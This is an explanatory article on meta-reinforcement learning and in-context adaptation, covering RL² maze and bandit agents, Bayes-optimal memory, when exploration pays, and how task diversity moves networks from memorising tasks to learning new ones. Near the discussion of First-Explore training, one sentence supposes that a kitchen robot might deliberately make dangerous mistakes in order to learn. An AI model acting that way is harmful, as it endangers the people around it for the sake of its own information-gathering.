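# In-context adaptation in agents trained on many generated tasks, and what it shows about agency

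## Tasks, training and adaptation without weight changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score for the results, and training changes it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Agents trained on a single problem tend to be good at little else. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained neural-network agents on thousands of different problems, and later on far more. Some of these agents get better at a problem they have never met within a few attempts, even though the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed. This ability is called in-context adaptation. In the best-known case, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's adaptive agent solved unfamiliar puzzles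 in a simulated 3D world within minutes, about as fast as practised human players.

Agents trained on varied tasks came to adapt to new tasks and to explore them. Some take this as evidence that varied environments produce agency, meaning the capacity of a system to pursue goals by flexible control of its own behaviour. (The environmental complexity thesis, an older idea in philosophy, makes a related claim about why minds evolved.)

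The answer matters because it bears on whether agency can appear in a trained system that nobody designed to have it. The developers of these agents chose the tasks, the scoring and the network architecture. If variety in the tasks is then enough to produce agency, it could appear in any system whose developers broaden its training to make it more useful, and leaving agency out of the design would not prevent it. If the experiments show only that agents become quick at solving one family of puzzles, they do not support this concern. Agency also comes in degrees and has parts that can occur separately, so the answer may well be yes for some parts and no for others.

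### One agent in one maze

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) placed an agent in a five-by-five maze with a target in a randomly chosen cell. At each time step, the agent received an observation (a small colour image of what lay in front of it) and picked an action (a basic movement). It also received rewards of +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each time step, and −0.001 for hitting a wall.

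The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it has observed to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for its size: with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Leaving discounting and wall bumps aside, a ten-step route through the maze of Duan and colleagues earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a forty-step route earns 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Training runs the policy over and over and adjusts it to raise the average return, which in this maze means finding the target by shorter routes.

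The agent never sees the maze from above, so the maze is only partially observable. Places that require different actions can look the same, such as two places with a view of identical doors, and a policy that uses only the current image has to treat them alike. An agent can distinguish between them by keeping some record of what it has already seen, and adaptation will take place in that record.

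### Weights and memory

A neural network agent can store what it learns in its weights or in its memory. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, and training changes them slowly, over a very large number of steps. The memory changes at every step while the agent acts. In Duan and colleagues' maze agent, the memory was a set of 256 numbers that the network updated and fed back to itself. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, memory usually means a stretch of past observations, actions and rewards that the network rereads at each step. Researchers call that stretch the context, hence the term "in-context".

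Duan and colleagues let the agent try each maze twice. They fed it its previous action and reward along with each new image, and cleared its memory only when a new maze began. They trained it to increase the total reward across both attempts. They wrote no rules for searching a maze or returning to a target, but they chose to keep the memory between attempts and to count the second attempt, so an agent that remembered the maze could earn more reward. The weights were frozen after training, so any improvement from the first attempt to the second had to come through the memory.

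Other agents adapt by changing their weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) describes a way to find starting weights from which a little further training greatly improves an agent's performance on a new task. In a new maze, for example, the agent collects a few runs and then adjusts its weights. Meta-reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning across many tasks that rewards an agent for learning each new one quickly. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) use a robot cook and a hot stove to compare adaptation through weights with adaptation through memory. A robot that adapts through its weights may touch the stove several times before it has enough data for a useful adjustment, whereas one that adapts through memory can stop after a single touch. However, memory-based agents often do badly on tasks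 unlike those in their training, so a robot that has never encountered a stove is unlikely to work out how to use one.

An agent with a memory does not necessarily use it. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose testing this by showing the agent the same observation after two different histories, with the weights fixed, and checking whether its actions differ. The difference must also raise the return in the task that the history indicates. A transformer trained on many tasks can fail this test by ignoring its context.

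Recent systems do not fit neatly into the division between weights and memory. Language-model agents can write down lessons from earlier attempts and read them later. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) groups this practice with in-context learning because the weights do not change. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) counts the saved record as a third place for adaptation, in addition to context and weights.

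### Many mazes

A task is one problem an agent can face, consisting of a world, its rules and a reward. A task distribution is the collection of tasks used in training, together with the probability of drawing each. The tasks mostly share the same kinds of states and actions and differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting points, Beck and colleagues note, although in principle they could have nothing in common. Designing thousands of mazes by hand is impractical, so researchers use procedural generation, in which a program makes each task with some random choices, as some video games do to build a new level for every play.

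Duan and colleagues generated 1,000 combinations of maze layout and target position for training and another 1,000 for testing. The test mazes are held-out tasks, meaning the agent never trained on them. Held-out tasks are a harder test the more they differ from the training tasks. The test mazes came from the same generator and were the same size as the training mazes, so the agent had met thousands of very similar situations. As a harder test, Duan and colleagues also put the agent in nine-by-nine mazes, a size it had not trained on.

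A trial is one attempt at a task, from its starting state to its end. An episode is a series of trials at the same task, across which the agent keeps its memory. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses the terms this way, but Duan and colleagues and Beck and colleagues swap them, which makes their results easy to misread.

An agent's performance on its first trial of a new task is called zero-shot, and its performance after a few trials is called few-shot. The terms come from other parts of machine learning, where they refer to how many examples a system gets for adapting to a new task (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*). The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents with memory, which can also learn during the first trial, for instance by remembering which corridors were dead ends.

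Training cannot make zero-shot performance perfect in these mazes, because the target is out of sight and randomly placed, so the agent's first route will often be longer than necessary. Training can improve how the agent searches and how it then uses what it found. In small mazes, Duan and colleagues' agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in its first trial and 39.1 in its second, about a quarter fewer. In large mazes, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The second route was no longer than the first in 91.7 per cent of small mazes and 71.4 per cent of large ones.

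These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best of several training runs, and the runs differed greatly depending on their random starting weights. The best agent did learn to adapt, but inconsistently. It sometimes searched from scratch for a target it had already found. When Duan and colleagues let it continue past the two trials used in training, its routes in small mazes grew slightly longer again, to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps.

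### Four policies that can look alike

An agent that reaches the target in mazes it has never seen may be doing any of four different things, which are easy to confuse.

An agent that does well on new tasks may be following one rule that works in all of them. For example, a walker who keeps a hand on the right-hand wall will go through every corridor of any maze whose walls all connect. This robust policy is the same in every maze, and the hundredth trial goes just as the first did. Wall-following is slow, so it is a poor choice when every step is penalized. But when tasks differ only in ways that leave the best action unchanged, a single fixed policy can be optimal, and adapting would not improve on it.

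A second possibility is that the agent reads the maze from a visible cue. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) used a long corridor ending in a junction, with the goal on one side or the other. In their passive version, a cue at the starting point shows which side is correct. An agent that remembers the cue earns a return of 1.0, while an agent without memory can only guess and averages 0.5. Transformer agents solved this task even when they had to remember the cue for 1,500 steps, but they did not need trial and error because the cue gave them the answer at the start. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes agents that only act on a stated goal for much the same reason, because they do not improve in context.

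Without a cue, the agent has to learn the maze over several trials. The differences between mazes are then hidden variation, because they change the best action and the agent can discover them only by acting or watching. Duan and colleagues' agents, which took shorter routes the second time, are an example. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) reports a clearer case, in which an agent searches on its first trial and goes straight to the goal on its second. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes agents in random ten-by-ten mazes that start with roundabout routes and later find shortcuts, provided they keep their memory each time they reach a goal.

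These results don't yet show agents exploring in order to learn. In the maze of Duan and colleagues, finding the target is rewarded on the first trial as well as the second, so an agent seeking only immediate reward would search anyway and learn the layout as a by-product. The active version of the corridor task rules this out. Ni and colleagues moved the cue one step behind the starting point, so the agent must first walk away from the junction, and it benefits from doing so only at the very end. Neither of the network types they tried could learn this at a length of 250 steps, although the transformer had learned the passive version at six times that length. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of connecting a final reward with an action taken hundreds of steps earlier. *MATE* (2026) makes the active task stricter by adding a false cue at the start.

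Exploration can also reduce immediate reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) uses random mazes with three reward locations, each with a 30 per cent chance of giving +1 and otherwise giving −1. A first visit to any of them loses 0.4 on average, so an agent that considers only the current trial should stay where it is. Over several trials, however, the agent can return to a location that gave +1 for the same reward and avoid one that gave −1. Each later trial is therefore worth 0.3 on average, and two of them more than make up for the expected loss on the first visit. The standard meta-reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison all did poorly, and in four of the five runs of one method the agent barely moved. Agents can thus learn well from what they happen to experience and still fail to seek out experience that lowers their immediate reward.

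Wiping the memory between trials helps distinguish these policies. A wall-follower is unaffected, and an agent that read a cue at the start reads it again, but an agent that had learned the maze goes back to searching. An experimenter can detect exploration for the sake of information by varying the number of trials that remain. As Beck and colleagues explain, exploration is more worthwhile when more trials are left. In the mazes with mostly negative rewards, visiting an untried location is worthwhile early in the episode but never on the last trial, so an agent that visits untried locations equally often at both points is not exploring to gain information.

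## How a memory trained across many tasks becomes a learning algorithm

Two papers described the method behind the maze agent in November 2016. Duan and colleagues called it RL², and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). In both versions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights of a network with a memory, and the trained network then uses that memory to learn new tasks quickly. This faster way of learning results from how tasks, memory and reward are arranged in training, rather than from anyone programming it.

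### The training loop

The maze agent's training followed a general loop:

1. A program draws a task from the task distribution and resets the agent's memory.
2. The agent goes through several trials of that task without a memory reset.
3. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its own previous action and the reward that followed. Duan and colleagues also gave it a signal marking the end of a trial.
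4. After a batch of such episodes on different tasks, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the return of whole episodes. Then the cycle starts again.

The reward input is essential. When Wang and colleagues removed only this input, their agents performed at chance, because the memory recorded what the agent had done but not whether it had worked. The return also has to cover the whole episode. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that this gives the agent a reason to explore quickly, since what it finds out early can raise its reward in every later trial.

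Training looks for the weights w that maximise

J(w) = Σₘ P(m) · E[G | m, w]

where m is a task, P(m) is the probability of drawing it, and G is the return over all trials of an episode. E is the average over chance events in the task and in the agent's own choices. The formula contains no term for learning. It is an average score, and the agent has to use the same weights in every task. But the same weights can produce different behaviour when the memory holds different contents, so an agent facing hidden variation can score well only by using its memory.

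### What the trained networks learned

Both groups tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, with unknown payoffs. Wang and colleagues used two arms, each paying 1 with its own randomly drawn probability, and gave the agent 100 pulls per episode. After 20,000 training episodes, the frozen network did better than two standard methods designed by people. One of these, Thompson sampling, draws a random guess at each arm's payoff in line with the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest guess. The network did somewhat worse than the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the optimal choice in such problems. (These results average the best five of 100 training settings.)

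The learned procedure differed from the algorithm that trained it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues made the payoff probabilities change slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. An agent should give more weight to recent results when the probabilities change quickly. The trained network did so, even though its weights were frozen and its only information about the rate of change came from its own rewards.

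The procedure also reflected the training tasks. In another set of bandits, the two payoff probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Agents trained on these linked arms did better than agents trained on independent arms when the test arms were linked, and worse when the test arms were independent. A learning ability that looks general can therefore rely on assumptions that hold only in the training distribution.

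A third experiment adapted a classic study of monkeys. In each episode, the agent chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar images, one of which always earned a reward and the other a penalty. Its first choice had to be a guess. From the second trial on, the successful agents always chose the rewarded image, even if they had picked the other one first. However, only 43 per cent of training runs with the better of two network designs reached this level.

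### Why the best possible agent is Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* what this kind of training leads to when it fully succeeds. Their argument is easiest to follow for prediction. Suppose each training task uses one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The network sees the tosses so far and must estimate the probability that the next one will be heads.

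Out of 1,000 training sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 450 of them from the heads-biased coin and 50 from the other. The second toss is also heads in 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, or 410 in total. After one head, the network has received the same input in all 500 sequences, so it must give the same probability of a second head in all of them. The probability with the lowest average error, on the standard measure for probability forecasts, is 410 out of 500, or 82 per cent.

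Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the same figure. After one head, the probability that the coin is the heads-biased one is 90 per cent, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that minimises its average error arrives at the Bayesian answer without being given the rule, because among training episodes that share a history, each task occurs in the proportion that Bayes' rule gives.

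For an agent that acts, let h be the history of observations, actions and rewards in the current episode. The probability of each task given that history is

P(m | h) ∝ P(m) · P(h | m)

The agent's own choices do not count as evidence here, since it made them without knowing the task. Only their results count. The highest return the agent can expect from this point on is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₘ P(m | h) · E[r + γV(h′) | m, h, a]

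where a is the next action, r is the reward it brings, and h′ is the history extended by that action and its result. A policy that always picks the maximising action is Bayes-optimal: no agent that starts from the same task distribution and has seen the same history can expect to earn more. It is also the policy that maximises J(w), provided the network can represent it.

The agent only needs to remember a summary that has the same implications for what to do next as the whole history. Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, so heads then tails can lead to the same memory state as tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts for counts of heads and tails.

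Training may stop short of the optimum that the result describes, either because the network is too small or because the training algorithm fails to find the right weights. Duan and colleagues' bandit agents had the second problem. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, the agent's average total reward was 78.7, about the same as the Gittins index at 78.3. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it was 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network closed the gap when it was trained to imitate choices made with the Gittins index, so it was capable of the better policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Ortega and colleagues add that the theory gives no guarantee for histories unlike those in training, including longer ones.

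They also argue that this kind of learning can arise without anyone setting up separate tasks. A learner with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, keeps returning to the same memory states, and the stretches between these returns can act as different tasks. The developer then has little control over what the memory learns to do. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, but it bears on whether adaptation can appear in systems that nobody designed to adapt.

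### Testing the theory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on tasks simple enough for them to calculate the optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin tosses or draws from a bell curve, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task.

They first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far their forecasts differed. In the bandit tasks, several policies can be equally good, so they compared the rewards earned instead. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both measures. Networks that started with different random weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the optimal behaviour.

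Identical behaviour could still come from different internal workings, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared memory states. They trained a second network to translate the trained agent's memory states into those of the optimal agent, and found that the optimal agent produced the right outputs from the translated states. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks stored more than they needed. An optimal predictor has the same state after two heads and one tail in any order, but a trained network may have a different state for each order, which can't be recovered from the optimal predictor's single state.

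Similar states alone are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had states that translated well. This is because a large random network tends to give each history its own state, which preserves all the information by accident. The evidence is stronger when the outputs also match.

These tasks are tiny compared with a maze, and Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. Training on reward may also be an inefficient way to produce such memory states. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeats the comparison on small tasks, including two-armed bandits, and reports a closer match to the optimal states when the network also contains modules trained to make predictions.

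### Inside networks that solve larger tasks

For larger tasks, researchers usually can't calculate the optimal agent, but they can examine how a trained network chooses its actions. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, did this with a small transformer. They gave it a record of another agent's exploration of an unfamiliar environment and trained it to choose the best action from a given place. In five-by-five grids, it achieved near-maximal returns once the record included a single visit to the reward. In over 60 per cent of tests, it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

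The network's method matched neither of the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn how much reward to expect from each place or action, while model-based methods plan ahead using a model of the environment. In branching mazes, Fang and Rajan could decode reliable estimates of future reward from the network only within two or three steps of the goal, too close to guide a whole route. A planner would need memories of the places between its position and the goal, but the network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to them.

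In the grids, the network apparently computed its own position and the goal's, then moved towards the goal. In the branching mazes, it marked the remembered steps that lay on the path from the entrance to the goal, and otherwise headed back towards the entrance. This default works well because the best action leads deeper into the maze in only 6 of the 127 places. In both cases, the network had learned a shortcut specific to one family of tasks.

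This makes it risky to infer an agent's method from its behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave their agent a two-step task from neuroscience, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other. If an unusual transition is followed by a reward, an agent that understands the transitions should change its first choice. Their agent did, which neuroscientists commonly take as a sign of model-based planning, though Wang and colleagues noted that other interpretations were possible. Fang and Rajan's network would also have looked like a planner from its behaviour. But they trained it on correct actions and supplied the exploration, so their findings cover how a network uses evidence but not how it seeks it.

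Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, studied agents that had to find their own evidence and learned from reward. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. It carries a small summary of earlier experience, which the network rewrites every 32 steps. Clearing the summary in the trained agent removed the benefit of carrying it. When the researchers replaced it with a summary from a different room, the agent tended to go on its next attempt to where the key had been in that other room. They could also calculate the key's position from the summary with a linear formula. The summary holds information about the current task and controls what the agent does, as the Bayesian account predicts, but these tests do not establish that the agent is optimal.

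The same experiments support Ortega and colleagues' warning about longer histories. Training episodes lasted at most 500 steps. When the researchers ran the agents for 4,000 steps in one repeated maze, a transformer that kept its entire history ended up reaching 0.8 goals per 500 steps, while the agent with the fixed-size summary reached 26.6.

### When adaptation is worth anything

A simple example shows how an agent can gain reward by adapting. In each episode, a reward of 1 lies on the left with probability p and otherwise on the right. It stays there for all six trials, and the agent picks a side in each trial.

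With p = 0.5, an agent without memory earns 0.5 per trial on average, or 3 in total. An agent with memory also earns 0.5 on its first trial, but afterward it knows where the reward is, whichever side it picked, so it collects 1 on each of the other five trials, for a total of 5.5. With p = 0.95, the agent without memory always goes left and earns 6 × 0.95 = 5.7, while the agent with memory earns 0.95 + 5 = 5.95.

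For any p of at least 0.5, memory adds 5(1 − p) to the total. That is 2.5 in the first case, 0.25 in the second, and nothing when the reward is always on the left. The number of tasks is two in both cases, and the tasks themselves are the same. The difference lies in how uncertain the agent is about which task it faces. A large and varied collection of tasks may therefore give little reason to adapt if one policy is right nearly all the time, or if the agent can see at once what to do. (How many tasks an agent needs in training before it adapts at all is a separate matter.)

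In this example, either choice reveals where the reward is, so the agent does not need to explore, in the sense of giving something up to learn.

### When exploration pays

Suppose instead that a safe option always gives a reward of 0.6. An unknown option is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time throughout the episode.

With one trial, the safe option is better because it gives 0.6, while the unknown one gives 0.5 on average. With two trials, an agent that always plays safe earns 1.2. An agent that tries the unknown option first earns 0.5 on average, then picks the better option, which gives 1 half of the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average, for an average total of 1.3. With six trials, trying the unknown option first earns an average of 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.5, compared with 3.6 for playing safe.

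Over n trials, the gain from trying the unknown option is 0.2n − 0.3, because trying it lowers reward by 0.1 on the first trial and raises it by 0.2 on every later trial. An agent that maximises total reward will therefore explore when there are at least two trials, and stop when the information can no longer help. It needs no bonus for curiosity or novelty. In the equation for V(h), V(h′) already includes the value of information, because a more informative history allows better choices later.

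Wang and colleagues' 2016 agents learned to give up immediate reward for information. In an eleven-armed bandit, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identified the arm that gave 5. On the first pull, this informative arm returned 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. But the agent had five pulls, and pulling the informative arm once and the best arm four times earns 20.55 on average, whereas searching the ten arms one by one earns 11. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the best one.

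### The conditions for exploring without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that exploration arises from reward alone under three conditions. The same task must recur, so that information stays useful. The agent must be able to remember earlier trials. And training must give early actions credit for rewards in later trials.

The example with the safe option depends on all of these. If there is only one trial, the information comes too late. If the agent has no memory, it can't act on what it found, and six tries of the unknown option earn 3 on average, while six of the safe one earn 3.6. If there are two trials and training counts the second less than half as much as the first, the gain of 0.2 in the second trial no longer makes up for the loss of 0.1 in the first.

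Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights to play a three-armed bandit and cross small grids containing holes. They then removed the conditions one at a time. They also varied how many times a task repeated before a new one replaced it. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 1 means the performance of an agent that already knows the solution.

| Average trials per task | Bandit | Grid |
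|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Performance also depended on how much the agent could remember. In the grids, cutting the context from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12. In the bandit, where trials are much shorter, the agent still managed with 64 tokens but fell to chance at 32.

The third condition held only in part. When Rentschler and Roberts trained agents on only the current trial's reward, the score in the grids dropped from 0.67 to 0.41, but the bandit agents performed about as well as before. They suggest that the network's payoff estimates vary irregularly with its context and so act like the random guesses in Thompson sampling. An agent that follows such estimates will sometimes try an arm that is not the best on average. They did not show that this happens inside the network.

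The bandit result is also compatible with the need for long-range credit. If no arm looks better than the others in advance, an agent loses no expected reward by trying one, and it can switch whenever an arm gives poor rewards. But if a safe option gives 0.6 and an unknown one averages 0.5, an agent that has accurate estimates and maximizes only the current trial's reward will never try the unknown one. A test of exploration should therefore require the agent to give up immediate reward to gain information. Rentschler and Roberts used total reward as their main measure, which cannot by itself distinguish deliberate information-seeking from useful randomness.

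### Why training can miss the exploratory strategy

Even when the best policy includes exploration, training may never find that policy, because the agent does not know at first how to use what it discovers. Suppose that in the six-trial example it tries the unknown option and then chooses between the two options at random. Its expected reward is 0.5 + 5 × 0.55 = 3.25, less than the 3.6 from always choosing the safe option. Exploring gives a higher expected reward only when the agent picks the better option on more than 64 per cent of the later trials. Until then, training pushes it towards the safe option, and an agent that always chooses that option gets no practice in using information.

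*First-Explore, then Exploit* demonstrates this trap in a similar bandit. One arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others averaged 0, although some gave more than 0.5. The best policy over 100 pulls was to search for a high-reward arm and stay with it. In four of five training runs, the RL² agent learned to pull only the safe arm and scored exactly 50, while Thompson sampling scored 123.3. When the safe arm gave 0 instead, so that searching no longer meant giving up expected reward, RL² did well. The version that failed met all three of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions, so those conditions are not sufficient, as Rentschler and Roberts concede. *First-Explore, then Exploit* suggests that DeepMind's adaptive agent may have the same weakness, because it always maximised the return of the current trial.

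A different problem arises when exploration sacrifices little reward but its first steps bring none. In the active corridor task of the previous section, the agent had to walk away from the junction to read a cue, and the reward came hundreds of steps later. Random behaviour almost never produces the whole sequence, so training has little to reinforce. One remedy, HyperX, adds a reward for visiting new states and reduces it to zero by the end of training. This helps with rare rewards, but it didn't overcome the trap in the experiments of *First-Explore, then Exploit*. In dark rooms where most of the hidden rewards were negative, HyperX averaged −0.2, RL² 0.2, and the paper's method 2.0.

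The optimal policy thus explores without a bonus, but training on reward alone may not find that policy. The successful experiments relied on another source of exploration. Wang and colleagues added a term to their bandit training that favoured random choices, strongly at first and then fading to zero. Rentschler and Roberts trained entirely on data from random actions, so their agent saw the results of exploration without first having to learn to explore.

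*First-Explore, then Exploit* trains two policies, one to earn as much as possible in the current trial and the other to gather experience that helps the first earn more. The exploring policy still gets no bonus for novelty, since its score comes from rewards that the other policy earns afterwards. Its own losses no longer count against it in training, which removes the trap. But a kitchen robot trained this way might deliberately make dangerous mistakes to learn from them, even if each one carried a penalty.

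## When varied training produces adaptation, and when it produces memorisation or a fixed rule

Whether an agent has a reason to adapt depends on how its training tasks differ, not only on how many there are. Three variants of the left-or-right example from the previous section show this.

### Irrelevant, visible and hidden differences

Suppose the reward is always on the left and a program paints the walls one of a million colours. There are a million tasks, but training favours a policy that ignores the walls and always goes left. Varying the colours is useful, since an agent trained only with grey walls may fail when the walls are red, but the agent that always goes left has nothing to learn during an episode.

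If the reward is equally likely to be on either side and a lamp hangs over the correct one, the tasks require different actions, but the agent can see which action is right. It can collect the reward on every trial without memory, so training gives it no reason to learn from its rewards. If someone removes the lamp after training, the agent can only guess.

Training rewards adaptation only when the lamp is also missing during training. The agent then can't see the difference between the tasks, and memory raises the average total from 3 to 5.5, as in the original example.

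Researchers found the same problem in image classification, where a network receives a few labelled examples of each new task. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) calls a set of tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve them all. When one model can solve them all, training may produce a network that ignores the examples, which does well on the training tasks but adapts badly to new kinds of image. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) describes a remedy that keeps the images the same but makes their labels conflict across tasks. The same image might be labelled "1" in one task and "4" in another, so the network can't work out the label from the image alone and has to use the task's examples.

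A developer can also do the reverse by accident. Adding a description of the task to an agent's observations, perhaps to speed up training, makes hidden variation visible and removes a reason for the agent to adapt.

### When learning costs more than it brings

Hidden variation does not guarantee adaptation either, because learning takes time and may reduce reward. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when learning is worthwhile in a bandit with two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other has an average reward μ that is fixed within an episode but drawn anew for each episode from a bell curve centred on −1, so it is usually, but not always, the worse choice.

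Three quantities determine what the agent should do. The spread of μ across episodes, σₚ, measures how much the tasks differ. The noise in each single payoff, σₗ, determines how many pulls the agent needs to estimate μ, and Lange and Sprekeler use it as a measure of task complexity. The number of pulls in an episode, T, is the agent's lifetime. If the agent spends its first n pulls on the uncertain arm and then stays with whichever arm looks better, its expected total reward is

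R(n) = −n + (T − n) · E[μ if μ̂ > 0, otherwise 0]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the n pulls. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average. In return, the agent collects μ on the remaining pulls in those episodes where the uncertain arm looks better than 0. If no n gives a positive total, the agent should never touch the uncertain arm.

A few cases, calculated from this formula, show how much the answer varies:

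| Spread between tasks (σₚ) | Noise per pull (σₗ) | Shortest episode in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 pulls |
| 1 | 0 | 14 pulls |
| 0.5 | 0 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 3 | about 370 pulls |

When the tasks differ little, the uncertain arm is so rarely better that checking it is worthwhile only in very long episodes. In the last case, by contrast, the uncertain arm is better in about one episode in six, as in the second row, and the agent would benefit from knowing when. But it needs about nine pulls to get a usable estimate, and the later gain makes up for those pulls only in a long episode.

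Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks with the RL² method across a grid of values for σₚ and σₗ. They measured exploration by testing the trained networks on bandits in which the uncertain arm was always worse and counting how often the networks pulled it. The results matched the theory. In one region of the grid the networks explored and then chose, and in the other they always took the certain arm, even when the uncertain arm gave more reward. A sharp boundary, set by the ratio of σₗ to σₚ, separated the two regions. Longer episodes moved the boundary so that exploring became worthwhile in noisier tasks.

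Close to the boundary, whether a network learned to explore depended on its random starting weights. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in these weights on a setting where exploring was slightly better in theory. Some explored, and others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

Lange and Sprekeler found similar results in a small maze that allowed more than two strategies. The maze held a low reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of five places and a high reward in one of eleven. The agent returned to the start after reaching any of them. Agents trained with short episodes repeatedly walked to the low reward. Those trained with longer episodes searched for the medium reward, and those trained with the longest searched for the high reward. The agents kept these strategies when the episode length changed.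 Agents trained on short episodes did worse in long episodes than agents trained on long ones, so giving an agent more time does not by itself make it explore more.

An agent can end up with a fixed rule either because the best action hardly varies between tasks or because it varies in ways that take too long to discover. If an agent shows no adaptation in a test, researchers can't tell which reason applies without varying the length of the training episodes.

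### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

An agent that does improve with experience may still be learning less than it seems. The network in the previous section that predicted tosses of two biased coins follows Bayes' rule exactly, but it only infers which of the two coins it has. Given a fair coin, it never infers that the coin is fair. After 51 heads and 50 tails, it predicts another head with 82 per cent probability, just as it did after a single head, because only the difference between the counts affects which of its two coins is more likely. A network trained on coins of every possible bias would predict a probability close to 50 per cent.

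The network trained on two coins has memorised its tasks and uses experience only to recognise which one it faces. Its predictions on those tasks improve as fast as possible, so a test on familiar tasks would make it look like an excellent learner. Researchers need held-out tasks to find out whether a network can learn something new, and several groups have measured how many training tasks a network needs before it can do so.

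In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. When trained on few tasks, it labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start and did not improve over the series, presumably because it could identify the task from the mixed pixels. With more training tasks, it improved over the series, but only on tasks from its training. It improved on new tasks only when the network was large enough and was trained on at least 8,192 tasks. Such a network, though trained only on digits, correctly labelled 62 per cent of images of clothing after 99 examples.

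Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples of an input list x with its output

y = w · x + noise

and had to predict the output for a new input. If w is certain to be one of the M lists from training, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of those lists, with most of the weight on the ones that fit the examples. If w can be any list, the best method is ridge regression, a standard formula that fits w to the examples while keeping its entries small.

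With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks predicted like the weighted average and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of each training task brought the networks closer to the weighted average. Above it, more examples brought them closer to ridge regression and made them better at new tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising across many variants of two prediction problems.

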